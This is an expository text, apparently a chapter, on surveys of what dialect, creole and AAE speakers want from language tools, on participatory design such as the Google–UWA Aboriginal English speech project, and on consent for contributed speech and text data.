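Replying in dialect is also less necessary than understanding it. A person who speaks both a dialect and Standard German can follow a weather forecast in Standard German, but won't get one if the assistant doesn't understand the question. Black users interviewed for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) described a similar obstacle in writing tools, whose automatic corrections distorted their meaning. They wanted the tools to recognise AAE and interpret it correctly.

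A machine that uses a dialect can also seem to be presented as a member of the community. Speakers use dialect with family and friends, and some may not see a company's product as part of that group. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some AAE speakers said that an AI agent using their dialect sounded like a prank, while others found it fun and relatable.

For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian and Nigerian English, compared pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair had dialect features that a user might write, and the other was worded as an assistant's reply. The speakers preferred the assistant's wording in 80.65% of cases and the user's wording in only 4.23%. They found many dialect features natural from a user but out of place from an assistant. They didn't necessarily want plain standard English, though, as one speaker praised an assistant-style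 reply as an excellent example of their dialect.

Transcription is an exception. Among the German respondents, 58% wanted software that writes their speech down in dialect, almost as many as the 61% who wanted it in Standard German. Transcribed dialect is also output, but the words are the speaker's own. People seem more wary of a machine that composes dialect than of one that records what they said, so developers should ask about transcription and generation separately.

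### Swiss and Low German speakers

The status of dialect differs greatly among the places where the 327 respondents lived. In Switzerland, people of all classes speak dialect and often reserve Standard German for writing. Low German, spoken in northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands, is officially recognized as a language and has several proposed spellings, but fewer and fewer people speak it. Blaschke and colleagues compared both groups' answers, again on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of the other respondents from Germany and Austria.

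| Proposal | Low German (58 people) | Swiss (46 people) | Other German and Austrian (191 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard spelling | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Spellchecker for the dialect | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Dialect speech to written Standard German | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Dialect speech to written dialect | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

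Swiss respondents wanted to speak to a machine in dialect (87% favoured an assistant that understands it) and have it write in Standard German, which fits how people there already divide their languages. Low German respondents wanted more tools that write the language, perhaps because they hope written use will help keep it alive.

However, about 70% of the Low German respondents were active in preserving their dialect, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians, and activists everywhere were keener on most tools. Activists gave spellcheckers an average score of 2.9 and non-activists 2.1, so a group with 70% activists would be expected to give them roughly 2.7. The Low German respondents gave them 3.7. Activism therefore cannot explain everything, and the regional difference is probably real for spellcheckers. Its exact size is uncertain because the Low German group had only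 58 people, who were also older than the rest.

If a developer used the overall results to plan one product for "German dialects", they would leave out the spellchecker. This would disappoint the Low German speakers, who may be the only group in the survey that wants one.

### What Black Americans wanted from chatbots

Sandoval and colleagues asked about output alone, but in much more detail. Their 104 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The questionnaire described seven situations, including an assistant for work, an assistant for personal tasks, a customer-service chatbot, automatic completion of emails and of text messages, and a talking character in an online course. In each one, participants chose how the system should behave:

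- always use standard English
- always use AAE
- detect which variety the user is using and match it
- offer a setting to switch between the two
- no preference, as long as the system works well

Participants mostly chose standard English or the setting that users control. They favoured standard English for formal uses such as email and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They accepted automatic matching more in text messages than elsewhere. When asked what could go wrong if chatbots used AAE, participants selected concerns including stereotypes, misunderstandings and cultural appropriation.

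Describing concrete situations was a good decision. If the question had just been "Should chatbots use African American English?", the same person might have said yes while thinking of a text to a cousin and no while thinking of a bank. Many AAE speakers code-switch, and their answers show they expect software to make the same distinctions between situations.

The support for a switch is harder to interpret. Choosing a switch commits respondents to nothing and takes nothing from anyone else, so it is the natural choice for people who are unsure. Some who chose it may never turn AAE on. Respondents clearly rejected a machine that always uses AAE, or one that makes the decision for them in a formal setting. A follow-up question about which setting should be the default would have been more useful to developers, because many users never change the default.

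Of the 104 participants, 81 had attended at least some college. People who spend more of their day speaking AAE might answer differently. Even a random sample of 104 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between the situations mean little. None of the five researchers described themselves as a speaker of AAE, although one was familiar with it. To make up for this, they asked Black Americans to comment on a pilot version.

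The survey had no question comparing a system that understands AAE with one that writes it, so it does not show whether the German respondents' preference for dialect input holds for AAE. The interviews in *Should AI Mimic People?* suggest that Black users want to be understood, but a survey with questions about both options for the same people would be better evidence.

### Creole, Alsatian and Indonesian speakers

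Creoles are languages that grew out of contact between several others, and like dialects they often have low prestige and no fixed spelling. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs*, Lent, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) talked to experts and surveyed 37 creole speakers recruited through Twitter and Reddit. Speech tools were the most widely wanted. Opinions on spellcheckers differed by language, as they did in the German survey. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed them, while Nigerian Pidgin speakers did not want a program to constrain how they write.

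Haiti has had an official academy for its creole since 2014, and Low German has several proposed spelling systems. People seem to want a spellchecker where their community is already working towards a written standard, and to resent one where they enjoy variety in writing.

The answers about Hawaiian Pidgin are the most useful for anyone working on a dialect. Its speakers, nearly all of them fluent in English, struggled to think of a reason for tools in Pidgin, but they complained that navigation apps misunderstood their accents and could not pronounce local street names. They wanted the English products they already had to work for them. Lent and colleagues found that adapting an English product in this way can be preferable to building a separate creole-only system. A developer who asks only "Do you want technology in your dialect?" could get a "no" from people who have trouble using the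 existing technology.

Thirty-seven people across many creoles are too few to show what speakers of any one creole want, and Lent and colleagues rely heavily on their conversations with experts. An expert can quickly describe a whole community but may not share its everyday problems.

Alice Millour's survey of speakers of Alsatian, a group of German-related dialects in eastern France, was far larger, with 1,224 respondents. According to Blaschke and colleagues, more of them wanted a spellchecker and automatic translation than did not, whereas the German survey found the opposite for spellcheckers. One possible reason is that French dominates in Alsace, so Alsatians who want to write something close to their speech cannot fall back on the standard language they learned at school. Even a sample this large may not be representative. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*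 (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) criticises the survey for not finding out enough about what respondents thought of the tools they already had.

Al Kautsar and colleagues ran their own online survey in late 2024. They distributed it through their professional networks, which included language teachers, journalists and local language groups, and offered ten prizes in a draw. Prizes attract people with little interest in the subject, which helps balance the enthusiasts, but they also tempt some people to answer carelessly or more than once. The researchers therefore hid three simple checks in the questionnaire, such as an addition problem, and looked for repeated phone numbers and email addresses. Of 861 responses, 811 passed the checks.

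Respondents rated six technologies for their regional language, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (3 × "very important" + 2 × "important" + 1 × "not very important") ÷ (3 × all answers)

Among Indonesians, search scored highest at 0.86, followed by translation at 0.77. Digital assistants, the favourite in Germany, came last at 0.66, which is still about what a tool would score if everyone called it "important". This order makes sense because Indonesia has more than 700 regional languages, and speakers of neighbouring languages often can't understand each other. Finding and translating information is therefore a daily problem in Indonesia, but not for a Bavarian who also speaks Standard German.

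The translation score is not fully comparable with the others, because the researchers calculated it from the number of reasons for translation that each person ticked. The sample also leaned towards educated people who were already online. The survey still found that speakers of three Javanese dialects had different priorities. Pandhalungan speakers were keener on assistants and less interested in translation, while Mataraman speakers put more weight on search. Results for a whole language may therefore be wrong for a particular dialect.

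### Correcting for too many activists

People who work to preserve a dialect are more likely to hear about a survey and finish it. If they also like a tool more than others do, the survey will overstate support. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the responses so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that 115 of 327 respondents (35%) are activists, and that 80% of the activists and 50% of the others favour a tool. That makes 92 activists and 106 others, or 198 people in all, and the survey reports 60.6% support. Now suppose that only 5% of all speakers are activists:

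support = (0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 50%) = 51.5%

The estimate has dropped from a comfortable majority to an even split. It now depends almost entirely on the 212 people who are not activists, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points, so nobody could tell whether most speakers want the tool.

The calculation requires the true share of activists, which is usually unknown, so the developer can try several values. If activists made up 15% of speakers, support would be 54.5%, and if they made up 1%, it would be 50.3%. If every plausible value leads to the same decision, the developer does not need to know the exact share.

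Reweighting also assumes that the non-activists who answered resemble those who did not, which is doubtful for an online survey about dialects and technology. Weighting cannot supply the views of, for example, a retired farmer who never saw the link. Only better recruitment, such as by telephone or at a local market, can fix this.

As a simpler check, Blaschke and colleagues recalculated the scores without the activists. Most scores fell, with the largest drop for spellcheckers, but the order of the tools hardly changed. The score for an assistant that understands dialect rose slightly, from 3.75 to 3.80, while the score for one that answers in dialect fell from 3.14 to 3.01. So activists did not create the preference for input over output, which was, if anything, stronger among other speakers.

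### How long the answers stay valid

The German respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT was released, and only 14% knew of any tool that supported their dialect, so they were mostly judging hypothetical products. Chatbots have since become common. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, reports that 58% of people aged 16 and over in Germany use AI. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults use chatbots, substantially more than in 2024, although a change in question wording makes the comparison less exact.

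Experience may well change what people want. In the Indonesian survey, respondents unfamiliar with digital assistants gave them a score 23% below the average. If familiarity creates interest, more German speakers might now want a chatbot that understands their dialect. But people who already like technology are more likely to try it, so the Indonesian result does not prove that experience changes what people want.

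The reasons against dialect output have held up better, because most of them don't depend on the quality of the software. A better model can imitate a village's dialect more closely, but it still has to choose a spelling and still isn't from the village. The comparisons in *DialectLLM*, which used replies from recent models, are consistent with this.

A developer who relies on an older survey should repeat a few of its questions, word for word, with a new group of speakers. It also helps to let people try a working assistant first, because their opinions are better evidence after five minutes of use than when they have to imagine one.

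### From answers to a decision

A survey is most useful when the developer has decided in advance which results would change the plan. The German results support first making existing voice assistants understand dialect, then letting users choose whether a transcript appears in dialect or Standard German, and then having the assistant reply in Standard German unless the user asks otherwise. For AAE, the results from Sandoval and colleagues support letting users switch between AAE and standard English, with standard English as the default in formal settings.

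Researchers sometimes cite a survey of what speakers want but build for a different use. Oberkircher and colleagues cite the German survey's finding that speakers want tools that process spoken dialect, but they designed their Saarbrücken recordings mainly for software that speaks it. Only 47% of the German respondents wanted written dialect read aloud, so the survey is not a good reason to study synthetic speech, though there are others. The recordings could also help to test speech recognition.

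Surveys also tend to describe tools without their drawbacks. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, explain one that few users would think of. Language models process text in fragments, and a word that stays whole in English may break into five or six fragments in dialect. Providers often charge by the fragment, and a model can process only a limited number at once, so a conversation in written dialect may cost more and reach that limit sooner. A questionnaire can ask the 52% who wanted a chatbot that understands their written dialect whether they would rather type Standard German if the answers were better or cheaper, as some of them might.

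A well-run survey can show that a dialect recogniser is worth building, but even a large majority in favour does not give developers permission to use people's voices. The German respondents agreed only that researchers could store and analyse their answers. Speakers may also want a tool without wanting to supply the data for it. In Indonesia, 92.6% of respondents were excited about AI, yet 11% opposed the use of public text or audio to build tools for regional languages, and this opposition did not depend noticeably on how excited they were.

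## Involving speakers in design decisions

In participatory design, speakers share in decisions such as what to build, how to record people, how to spell what they say, and when a product is good enough to release. In a survey, by contrast, the developer writes the questions and decides what to do about the answers. The term "participatory design" covers everything from one round of interviews to a vote on the budget, so a company's claim that it designed a product "with the community" means little unless the company explains which decisions the community shared in.

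### How much power each method gives

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on its urban programmes, set out the best-known scale of participation in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", because residents can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where residents can bargain with officials, outvote them or run the programme.

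Interviews are informative only if people can answer freely. Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English*, explain that Indigenous people in Australia tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive. They may also say yes to a non-Indigenous interviewer without fully understanding the question, a habit known as gratuitous concurrence. A developer who asked "Would you like your phone to understand Aboriginal English?" might hear yes from everybody without learning whether they want it. Group conversation tends to work better, because people feel less self-conscious than alone with a researcher.

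In a workshop, speakers can try a prototype, sort cards that describe possible features, and argue with one another, which shows the developer where they disagree. But the developer still makes the decisions. Speakers have more influence when they help write guidelines, for example on how transcribers should spell dialect words, because staff then apply rules the speakers helped write, though this gives them no say over anything the guidelines don't cover.

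Because an advisory committee meets repeatedly, it can respond to problems nobody foresaw. Arnstein would have called most such committees placation, since the people in charge can overrule them. A committee becomes a partner only when some decisions need its approval.

Joint control, in which speakers help choose the goal and decide how to spend the money, is rare. Masakhane, a network that builds language tools for African languages, comes close, because many of its researchers speak the languages they work on and use the results. But *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali, 2021) points out that its members collaborate through GitHub and Slack, which excludes people without a steady internet connection.

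Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who record or label data are doing work, often without credit. Consultation brings people in for a limited time to comment on somebody else's project. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power and benefit from the result. The distinction helps in reading developers' claims, since "two thousand community members took part" may mean only that they read sentences into a microphone.

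In *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation*, Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues (2025) assess participation by depth (how much control people have), breadth (how varied the participants are) and scope (which stages they join). For example, a committee of three professors with a veto has depth but little breadth, and a workshop held the week before launch has little scope.

Sign languages are not dialects, but hearing researchers often build tools for signers without involving them. Lepp and colleagues graded 111 papers on translating sign languages automatically. They put 83 at the lowest level, "denigration", where hearing researchers make the decisions without signers. In one of these, 11 hearing people learned some American Sign Language in a three-hour tutorial, and the researchers used recordings of their signing to develop a system. The name "denigration" seems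 harsh for the 79 papers that Lepp and colleagues judged to have no direct impact on signers. But only two papers reached the level where researchers take signers' opinions seriously and still make the final decision. None described joint decisions, which is striking in a field meant to serve signers.

### The Aboriginal English project

Google and the University of Western Australia are building a collection of Aboriginal English speech to improve speech recognition. They signed a research agreement in November 2023 and announced the project in February 2025 in *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology*, by Google's Ben Hutchinson. Celeste Rodríguez Louro and Glenys Collard lead the university's side. Collard belongs to the Nyungar people, whose country is the southwest of Western Australia.

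The project is unusually well documented, but its leaders wrote most of the account, and much of it describes plans. The account is good evidence of how they designed the work, but weaker on how the people they record experience it.

Google funded the project and set its technological goal of improving speech recognition for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Everyone else who took part, including the Aboriginal advisers, worked within that goal.

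Before they had secured funding, the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars in education, applied linguistics and language revitalisation to join an advisory committee. Advisers who join after a budget is approved can usually comment only on details. The university's ethics application included letters of support from advisers and from the Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies, a national research body. The committee then advised on how to collect recordings and on the prompts speakers would respond to. It will also advise on whether to publish the collection.

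The most important design decision was to avoid yarning, an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation. Rodríguez Louro and Collard had used it for *The Yarning Corpus* (2024), which contains 517,600 words of unscripted talk by 58 people aged 10 to 88. Yarning suits Aboriginal English because it happens in groups, follows the speakers' interests and doesn't depend on direct questions. Because speakers choose what to talk about, the earlier recordings include stories of dispossession, trauma and deaths by suicide, and the university keeps those recordings closed to outsiders.

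The new recordings are for Google's use, and the researchers expect to make them openly available, subject to the committee's advice. Rodríguez Louro and Collard therefore told their partners from the start that they would not use open yarning. Instead, Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned company, designed pictures and storyboards that prompt conversation about general topics and steer it away from sensitive ones.

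Using picture prompts instead of family stories makes the recordings safer but possibly less useful. A picture prompt may produce shorter and more careful speech, and Hutchinson and colleagues warn that speakers who feel uncomfortable may switch to standard English. A recogniser trained on such speech could work well for "lighter" Aboriginal English, which is closer to the standard variety, and still fail on "heavier" forms. Comparing how often dialect features occur in the two collections would show how much the prompts reduce them. Even if the reduction is large, the decision seems right, since a company can collect more speech later but cannot easily withdraw a story about somebody's death from an open dataset.

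People can speak in their own homes for the recordings, which the researchers consider more comfortable than a university or corporate office. Indigenous employees lead the collection. Because Aboriginal English varies by region, the project covers southwest Western Australia, the Pilbara in the state's north, Queensland and Alice Springs.

Writing the transcription rules required speakers' help because Aboriginal English has no national spelling standard. An Indigenous team led by Rodríguez Louro collected 776 YouTube videos, totaling about 111 hours, and counted a speaker as using Aboriginal English only if they used at least two features that set it apart from standard Australian English. The team drafted rules from these examples. Transcribers must write words from ancestral languages as spoken and add an English translation, and they must keep tags such as "unna" and "inni", which someone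 used to standard English might delete as noise. The rules will change as new cases arise and community members comment.

Transcription rules determine what a speech recogniser learns to write. Rodríguez Louro (2026), in *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*, describes typing "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, and seeing autocorrect change it to "Barolo". Other errors are harder to notice. In Wadeye, in the Northern Territory, a long silence can be part of a person's message, but transcribers usually mark it as hesitation or cut it. A speaker is more likely than an engineer to ask for a rule about silence.

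Collard and two other Indigenous staff members are to check the audio and transcripts before anyone else receives the recordings. They will erase stories about particular people and places, Indigenous knowledge, trauma and loss. This is close to delegated power on Arnstein's ladder because the staff can remove material without asking Google, although their power covers only a narrow matter.

### What participation achieved

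The project has since reported on interviews with Aboriginal English speakers about voice technology. In *‘We gotta act white’*, Rodríguez Louro (2025) describes a woman who asked a device to call her sister, but it called a former boss. Others put on a "customer service voice" at home to phone a friend while cooking or looking after children. Some blamed themselves, wondering whether they had a low IQ. The interviewees wanted devices to understand Aboriginal accents and words such as "dardy", which means cool, and warned that not all Aboriginal people sound the same.

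The interviews were Indigenous-led, but the article does not give the number of interviewees, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. It does suggest that at least some speakers share Google's goal. Earlier work by Hutchinson and Ned Cooper had also identified speech recognition as useful. But the interview findings appeared almost two years after Google and the university signed their agreement, too late to influence the choice of goal.

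The project has yet to demonstrate better recognition, and no accuracy results seem to have appeared. In September 2025, GDG AI for Science - Australia's *Aboriginal English Voices*, a notice for a talk by the project's leaders, described the dataset as still under way. SBS's *Google and language researchers team up to teach AI Aboriginal English* reported that the variety was due in Google services in mid-2026, but that cultural sensitivities and a lack of reference materials could delay it.

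Participation has therefore changed how the project collects, transcribes and screens speech. These changes are substantial, and a company working alone would probably have missed some of them. But participants did not decide whether speech recognition was the best use of the money. Hutchinson and colleagues mention that health campaigns in Aboriginal English benefit communities and that automatic translation might help to produce them. A committee that controlled the budget could have funded that instead. The company will also own any models it develops with the recordings, while the university keeps the recordings.

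Much of the influence came from within the research team. Rodríguez Louro and Collard recommended against yarning, in consultation with Hutchinson and the committee. A speaker who helps run the project attends the ordinary meetings where the team works out many of its decisions, though developers often treat a committee as the main way to involve a community.

### Ranking competing priorities

Speakers involved in design decisions may want different things. Mukhija and colleagues recommend using methods from economics and psychology to find out what people value most when they cannot have everything.

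The most direct method is to ask people what they would pay for a feature. Few can answer accurately, because they aren't used to putting a price on such things. "Would you pay 5 euros a month?" is easier to answer but inflates the result, since people tend to say yes. That would be a particular problem where gratuitous concurrence is common.

A researcher can also ask people to rate each product from 0 to 10. But one person's 8 may mean the same as another's 6, and people can rate every product highly. In a paired comparison, people instead say which of two products they prefer and how strongly. Mukhija and colleagues advise including whatever people use now as one of the options, so that they can reject all the new products.

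Choice experiments come closer to ordinary shopping. People see several products, each described by features such as its language, whether it uses voice or text, and its price, and pick one. They do this several times with different combinations. The researcher assumes that a product's value to a person is the sum of its features' values plus a random part that the researcher cannot observe. If V is the sum for each product, a common model (the multinomial logit) gives:

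probability of choosing A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(C))

Suppose dictation in dialect has a V of 1, and a dialect spellchecker and "neither" each have a V of 0. The model then predicts that 58% of people will choose dictation and 21% will choose each of the others. In practice, researchers work backwards from people's choices to the value of each feature. If understanding dialect adds 0.8 to V and each extra euro a month subtracts 0.2, people value that feature at 4 euros a month.

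People can also rank all the products. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, such as the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. This yields more information per person, but people get tired and order the bottom of a long list almost at random, so researchers can use only the top few ranks.

The model can also mispredict support when some options are similar. Suppose half of a community chooses dictation and half chooses an archive of recorded stories. The developer then adds a second dictation tool, almost identical to the first. Dictation supporters would presumably split between the two tools, leaving the archive at 50%. But in the model, a new option takes support from all the others in proportion, so it predicts a third for each and underestimates the archive. More flexible models avoid this, but the simplest precaution is not to offer near-duplicates.

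Measuring preferences by what people would pay raises a fairness problem, because people with little money cannot offer much for anything. Hutchinson and colleagues report that median incomes of Indigenous Australians are about 23% below those of other Australians. Comparing the two groups this way could make Indigenous speakers' needs look less important only because the speakers have less money. Asking people to divide ten points among the options would avoid this.

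An average can also hide a minority's needs. Suppose tool A is worth 5 points to each of 90 speakers and nothing to the other 10, while tool B is worth 3 points to each of the 100. Tool A has the higher average, 4.5 against 3. A developer who follows the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off would build B. Mukhija and colleagues discuss this principle but note that others may suit different situations. Statistics can't determine which principle to use, so the community should help choose one before anyone sees the results.

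Before running any of these experiments, a developer needs to know which features to include. One way to find out is laddering, in which an interviewer keeps asking why something matters. A person might say they want voice control to keep their hands free, so they can phone a sister while cooking, and that being in touch makes them feel safe. The developer may learn from these answers that a more reliable way to make calls would help more than a general assistant.

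Mukhija and colleagues illustrate their argument with three existing projects, but none used the full set of methods, so there is little evidence that these methods lead to better language tools. The methods also don't transfer power to speakers by themselves. Mukhija and colleagues propose a process in which technologists and other parties judge which of the community's values to foster. A choice experiment is therefore only a more careful form of consultation unless speakers also help choose the options and the developer commits to acting on the result.

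### A test of real influence

Three questions help to judge whether speakers had real influence:

- Which decision changed because of them?
- Who could have stopped the project?
- What happened after release?

When a project is asked which decisions changed because of speakers' input, a good answer names the original plan and what replaced it. Liang and Wassink revised a questionnaire after a Black community board commented on it. In the Aboriginal English project, prompts replaced yarning, the method the university's researchers had used before. "We held twelve workshops" does not answer the question because it describes only effort.

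Whether anyone had to take objections seriously depends on who could have stopped the project. Google could have stopped it by withdrawing its money, and the university could have declined to take part. The advisers had some leverage while the ethics application was being prepared, since they could have withheld their letters of support. Hutchinson and colleagues say the committee provided guidance and don't mention a veto. Individual speakers can refuse to record anything, but that only keeps their own voices out of the project.

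Developers most often leave the question about release unanswered. A committee may approve a recogniser that later gets worse, as happened for some minority accents in the systems that Metzger and colleagues tested. Or the company may sell it for a purpose that nobody discussed. Speakers still have influence after release only if someone tells them about such changes and they can act on them. It is too early to judge whether this will be true of the Aboriginal English project.

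Few projects on AAE would do well on this test. In their 2025 review, Cunningham and colleagues found that researchers who gathered community feedback too often consulted people without sharing decisions with them. Participatory work mostly stayed in pilots without lasting funding, and seldom extended to training models or testing them later. Companies did most audits of their products internally, without outside checks.

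Cunningham and colleagues suggest three causes: engineers, designers and linguists work separately; companies keep their data and models secret; and both universities and companies reward technical novelty more than careful participation. Their sample fits the first cause, with 31 papers from machine learning and language processing, 11 from the study of how people use computers, and only two from linguistics. The review covers only academic publications, so it leaves out community reports and may have missed projects led by speakers.

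To close the gap, Cunningham and colleagues propose that communities take part at six stages: defining the problem, collecting data, training, evaluation, release, and supervision after release. For the last stage they want standing bodies, such as community boards, with authority over updates, retraining and withdrawal. This would satisfy the test, but nobody has tried the whole scheme with a speech recogniser. The scheme also requires a company to let outsiders withdraw its product, and few companies have a reason to agree unless a law or a large customer requires it.

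### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. A company might hold a few workshops, change nothing important, and put photographs of the participants in its announcement. This can be worse than not consulting anyone, because critics find it harder to object to a product that a community seems to have approved. It also uses up participants' time and goodwill, which later projects may need.

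A common argument for limited participation is that it can still improve a product. Mukhija and colleagues describe INMT, a translation tool that researchers gave to community translators working on children's books for the Indian publisher Pratham Books. The researchers had designed it without the translators and asked for feedback afterwards. They found that the translators were distracted by constant suggestions and wanted to work on whole paragraphs, not separate sentences. The translators had not chosen the goal, but the researchers learned from their comments how to make the tool less annoying. Mukhija and colleagues add that asking earlier would have saved repeated work.

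This reply is convincing when speakers want the product. A recogniser that gets "dardy" right works better for the people who use it, whoever thought of building it. But if the software predicts a caller's race, speakers who help make it more accurate also make it more harmful. Limited participation is therefore easiest to defend when speakers have had a chance to reject the goal. The later interviews about voice technology are reassuring on this point, but speakers should still be asked in advance.

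A developer can also avoid the charge of participation-washing by describing participation accurately. "Aboriginal advisers helped design the prompts, and Google chose the goal" is less impressive than "co-designed with Aboriginal communities", but it lets readers see who had power over what. Hutchinson and colleagues state in their article that Google set the goal, which makes the charge hard to bring against their project, even though its advisers had no final say over its purpose.

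### Local participation and general-purpose models

Most dialect speakers use the same phone software as everyone else, which a company trains once and sells in many countries, rather than a recogniser built for their dialect. No company could negotiate every training decision with hundreds of dialect communities, whose requests would sometimes conflict. Even within southwest Western Australia, the name of one people and their language has at least three spellings, "Nyungar", "Noongar" and "Nyoongar".

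A company can keep one general model and still leave some decisions to users or communities, such as which spellings appear on the screen. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish between transcripts that a computer uses and transcripts that people read. If someone asks for a song, the spelling hardly matters as long as the right song plays. But if someone dictates a message to a cousin, changing "Blak" to "Black" removes a spelling that some Indigenous people choose deliberately.

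Communities can also influence a general model through its training data and tests. A few hundred hours of dialect speech can have little effect in a training set of hundreds of thousands of hours unless the company gives them extra weight. Contributors cannot tell whether their recordings made a difference, so a separate test for their dialect is essential.

The national average error rate would barely change if a speech recogniser got much better or worse for speakers of Aboriginal English. Indigenous people make up 3.8% of Australia's population and about 80% of them speak Aboriginal English, so its speakers are about 3% of Australians. If everyone used the recogniser equally and an update cut these speakers' error rate from 30% to 15%, the national rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. It would rise by the same amount if a later update reversed the gain.

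As a condition of taking part, a community could therefore ask the company to meet a minimum standard on the community's own test and to promise not to release any update that falls below it. This would give speakers a say in later versions, which a workshop during the original design cannot do, but no control over what the general model is for or whom the company sells it to. Hutchinson and colleagues make a more modest request, that developers of English-language technology for Australia state whether it supports Aboriginal English.

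## Consent from people who give speech or text

People who record sentences for a speech recogniser, or share messages written in dialect, give individual consent when they agree to a stated use. Their consent is valid only if they have the relevant information, understand it, decide without pressure and have a real chance to refuse. These conditions are hard to meet when the material will train a model, because nobody yet knows all the ways people will use it.

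### What valid consent requires

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to record for a system that narrates audiobooks. The finished model could also imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The paper concludes that people cannot be fully informed about uses that nobody can foresee. A speech recogniser only writes down what other people say, so the model poses less risk to its contributors. The recordings are riskier, because someone could later use them to build a different system. Developers who cannot list every future use can still tell contributors which uses they rule out and who will decide about new ones.

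Even with a clear consent form, people may not understand what they are agreeing to. They may know what a recording is but not that a model keeps what it learned from the recording after the developer deletes the file. For *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of speech in Kenyan languages, researchers briefed contributors and took questions before anyone could record. A developer can also ask a few contributors to explain the project in their own words. If several misunderstand its purpose, for example by thinking the recordings are for a museum, the developer needs to rewrite the explanation.

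Pressure to consent is easy to overlook because the person asking may not intend any. Pupils may find it hard to refuse a teacher, and employees a manager. Payment can have the same effect on someone who badly needs the money.

People can freely refuse to give their data only if they lose nothing else by refusing. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could. One of them, a volunteer moderator, knew that her work trained language models but could not stop it. Another felt that the only way to avoid contributing was to leave the community. A company that offers a dialect recogniser should therefore let speakers use it even if they don't let the company keep their recordings.

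People should also be able to refuse one part of a project and still join the rest. Participants in *RedVox* (2026), a set of recordings for testing the safety of speech models, could contribute without agreeing to public release. They were researchers in the field, so they probably understood this choice better than most contributors would.

### Saying yes without understanding

Gratuitous concurrence, the habit of saying yes to an outsider's question without fully understanding it, can make consent worthless. Conversations about consent are especially prone to it because they consist largely of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a researcher asks a speaker of Aboriginal English, "You understand that we may share this with other companies?" and then, "You know you can stop at any time?" The speaker says yes twice and signs. The researcher has a complete record of consent but can't tell from it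 whether the speaker understood.

Asking the speaker to explain the project back may not help, since that is another direct question and may feel just as awkward. An Indigenous colleague could instead discuss a story with a small group. In the story, a woman records some sentences, and two years later a company wants them for an advertisement. How people talk about her situation shows whether they understand that a recording can be passed on and used for something else. The researcher can also offer choices in which neither answer is "yes", such as keeping a recording at the university or also sharing it with Google. If the researcher leaves the form with people for a few days, nobody has to refuse face to face.

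Hutchinson and colleagues report that the university's ethics board and Google's privacy and legal teams reviewed the consent forms for the Aboriginal English project. Reviewers can check a form for missing clauses, but they cannot tell from it whether a speaker said yes regardless of whether they agreed, which is known as gratuitous concurrence. Researchers still should not doubt every yes from an Aboriginal speaker, because that would deny the person's ability to consent at all.

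### Broad, tiered and continuing consent

In broad consent, people agree once to a whole area of use, such as "research on speech technology". This takes little effort and allows uses that nobody had thought of but contributors would welcome. For example, recordings made for a dictation tool could later help test a hospital's phone line.

People may unknowingly agree to uses of their recordings or writing that they would have refused. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Govern With, Not For*, describe how this happened at the Library of Disfluent Voices, a public collection of recordings by people who stutter. Its organisers were short of time and took most of the release form from ChatGPT. The wording allowed a wide range of future uses, and one organiser realised only later that a technology company might want the recordings.

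Tiered consent lets people decide separately about each category of use, such as research, commercial products and public release. A single yes-or-no question would hide differences in how acceptable people find each use. In Li and colleagues' survey, American respondents gave commercial product development an average acceptance score of 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academic research and three other purposes each scored above 4.3.

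Each choice added to a consent form makes the form longer and the collection harder to manage. Four yes-or-no choices produce 16 combinations, so the data steward has to label every recording with its permissions and filter the collection before each use. The choices also go out of date. A form from 2010 that distinguished research from commercial use would probably not have mentioned voice cloning.

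Continuing consent, or dynamic consent, means the developer stays in touch with contributors and asks again when a new purpose arises. It deals best with unknown uses, because people decide once they know what the use is. But it takes staff time for as long as the collection exists, and it conflicts with anonymity. *AfriVoices-KE* separated recordings from names by giving each contributor a number. To ask people again, a steward has to keep and protect a list that links the numbers to names.

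Many contributors will also fail to reply. Suppose a steward writes to 200 people about a new use, 60% answer, and 90% of those agree. If silence counts as refusal, only 108 people's recordings can be used. The missing speakers may well be older or less comfortable with technology, and the recogniser may then work less well for people like them. If silence counts as agreement, the project is relying on broad consent to future uses from everyone who doesn't reply, and only notifying them of each new use.

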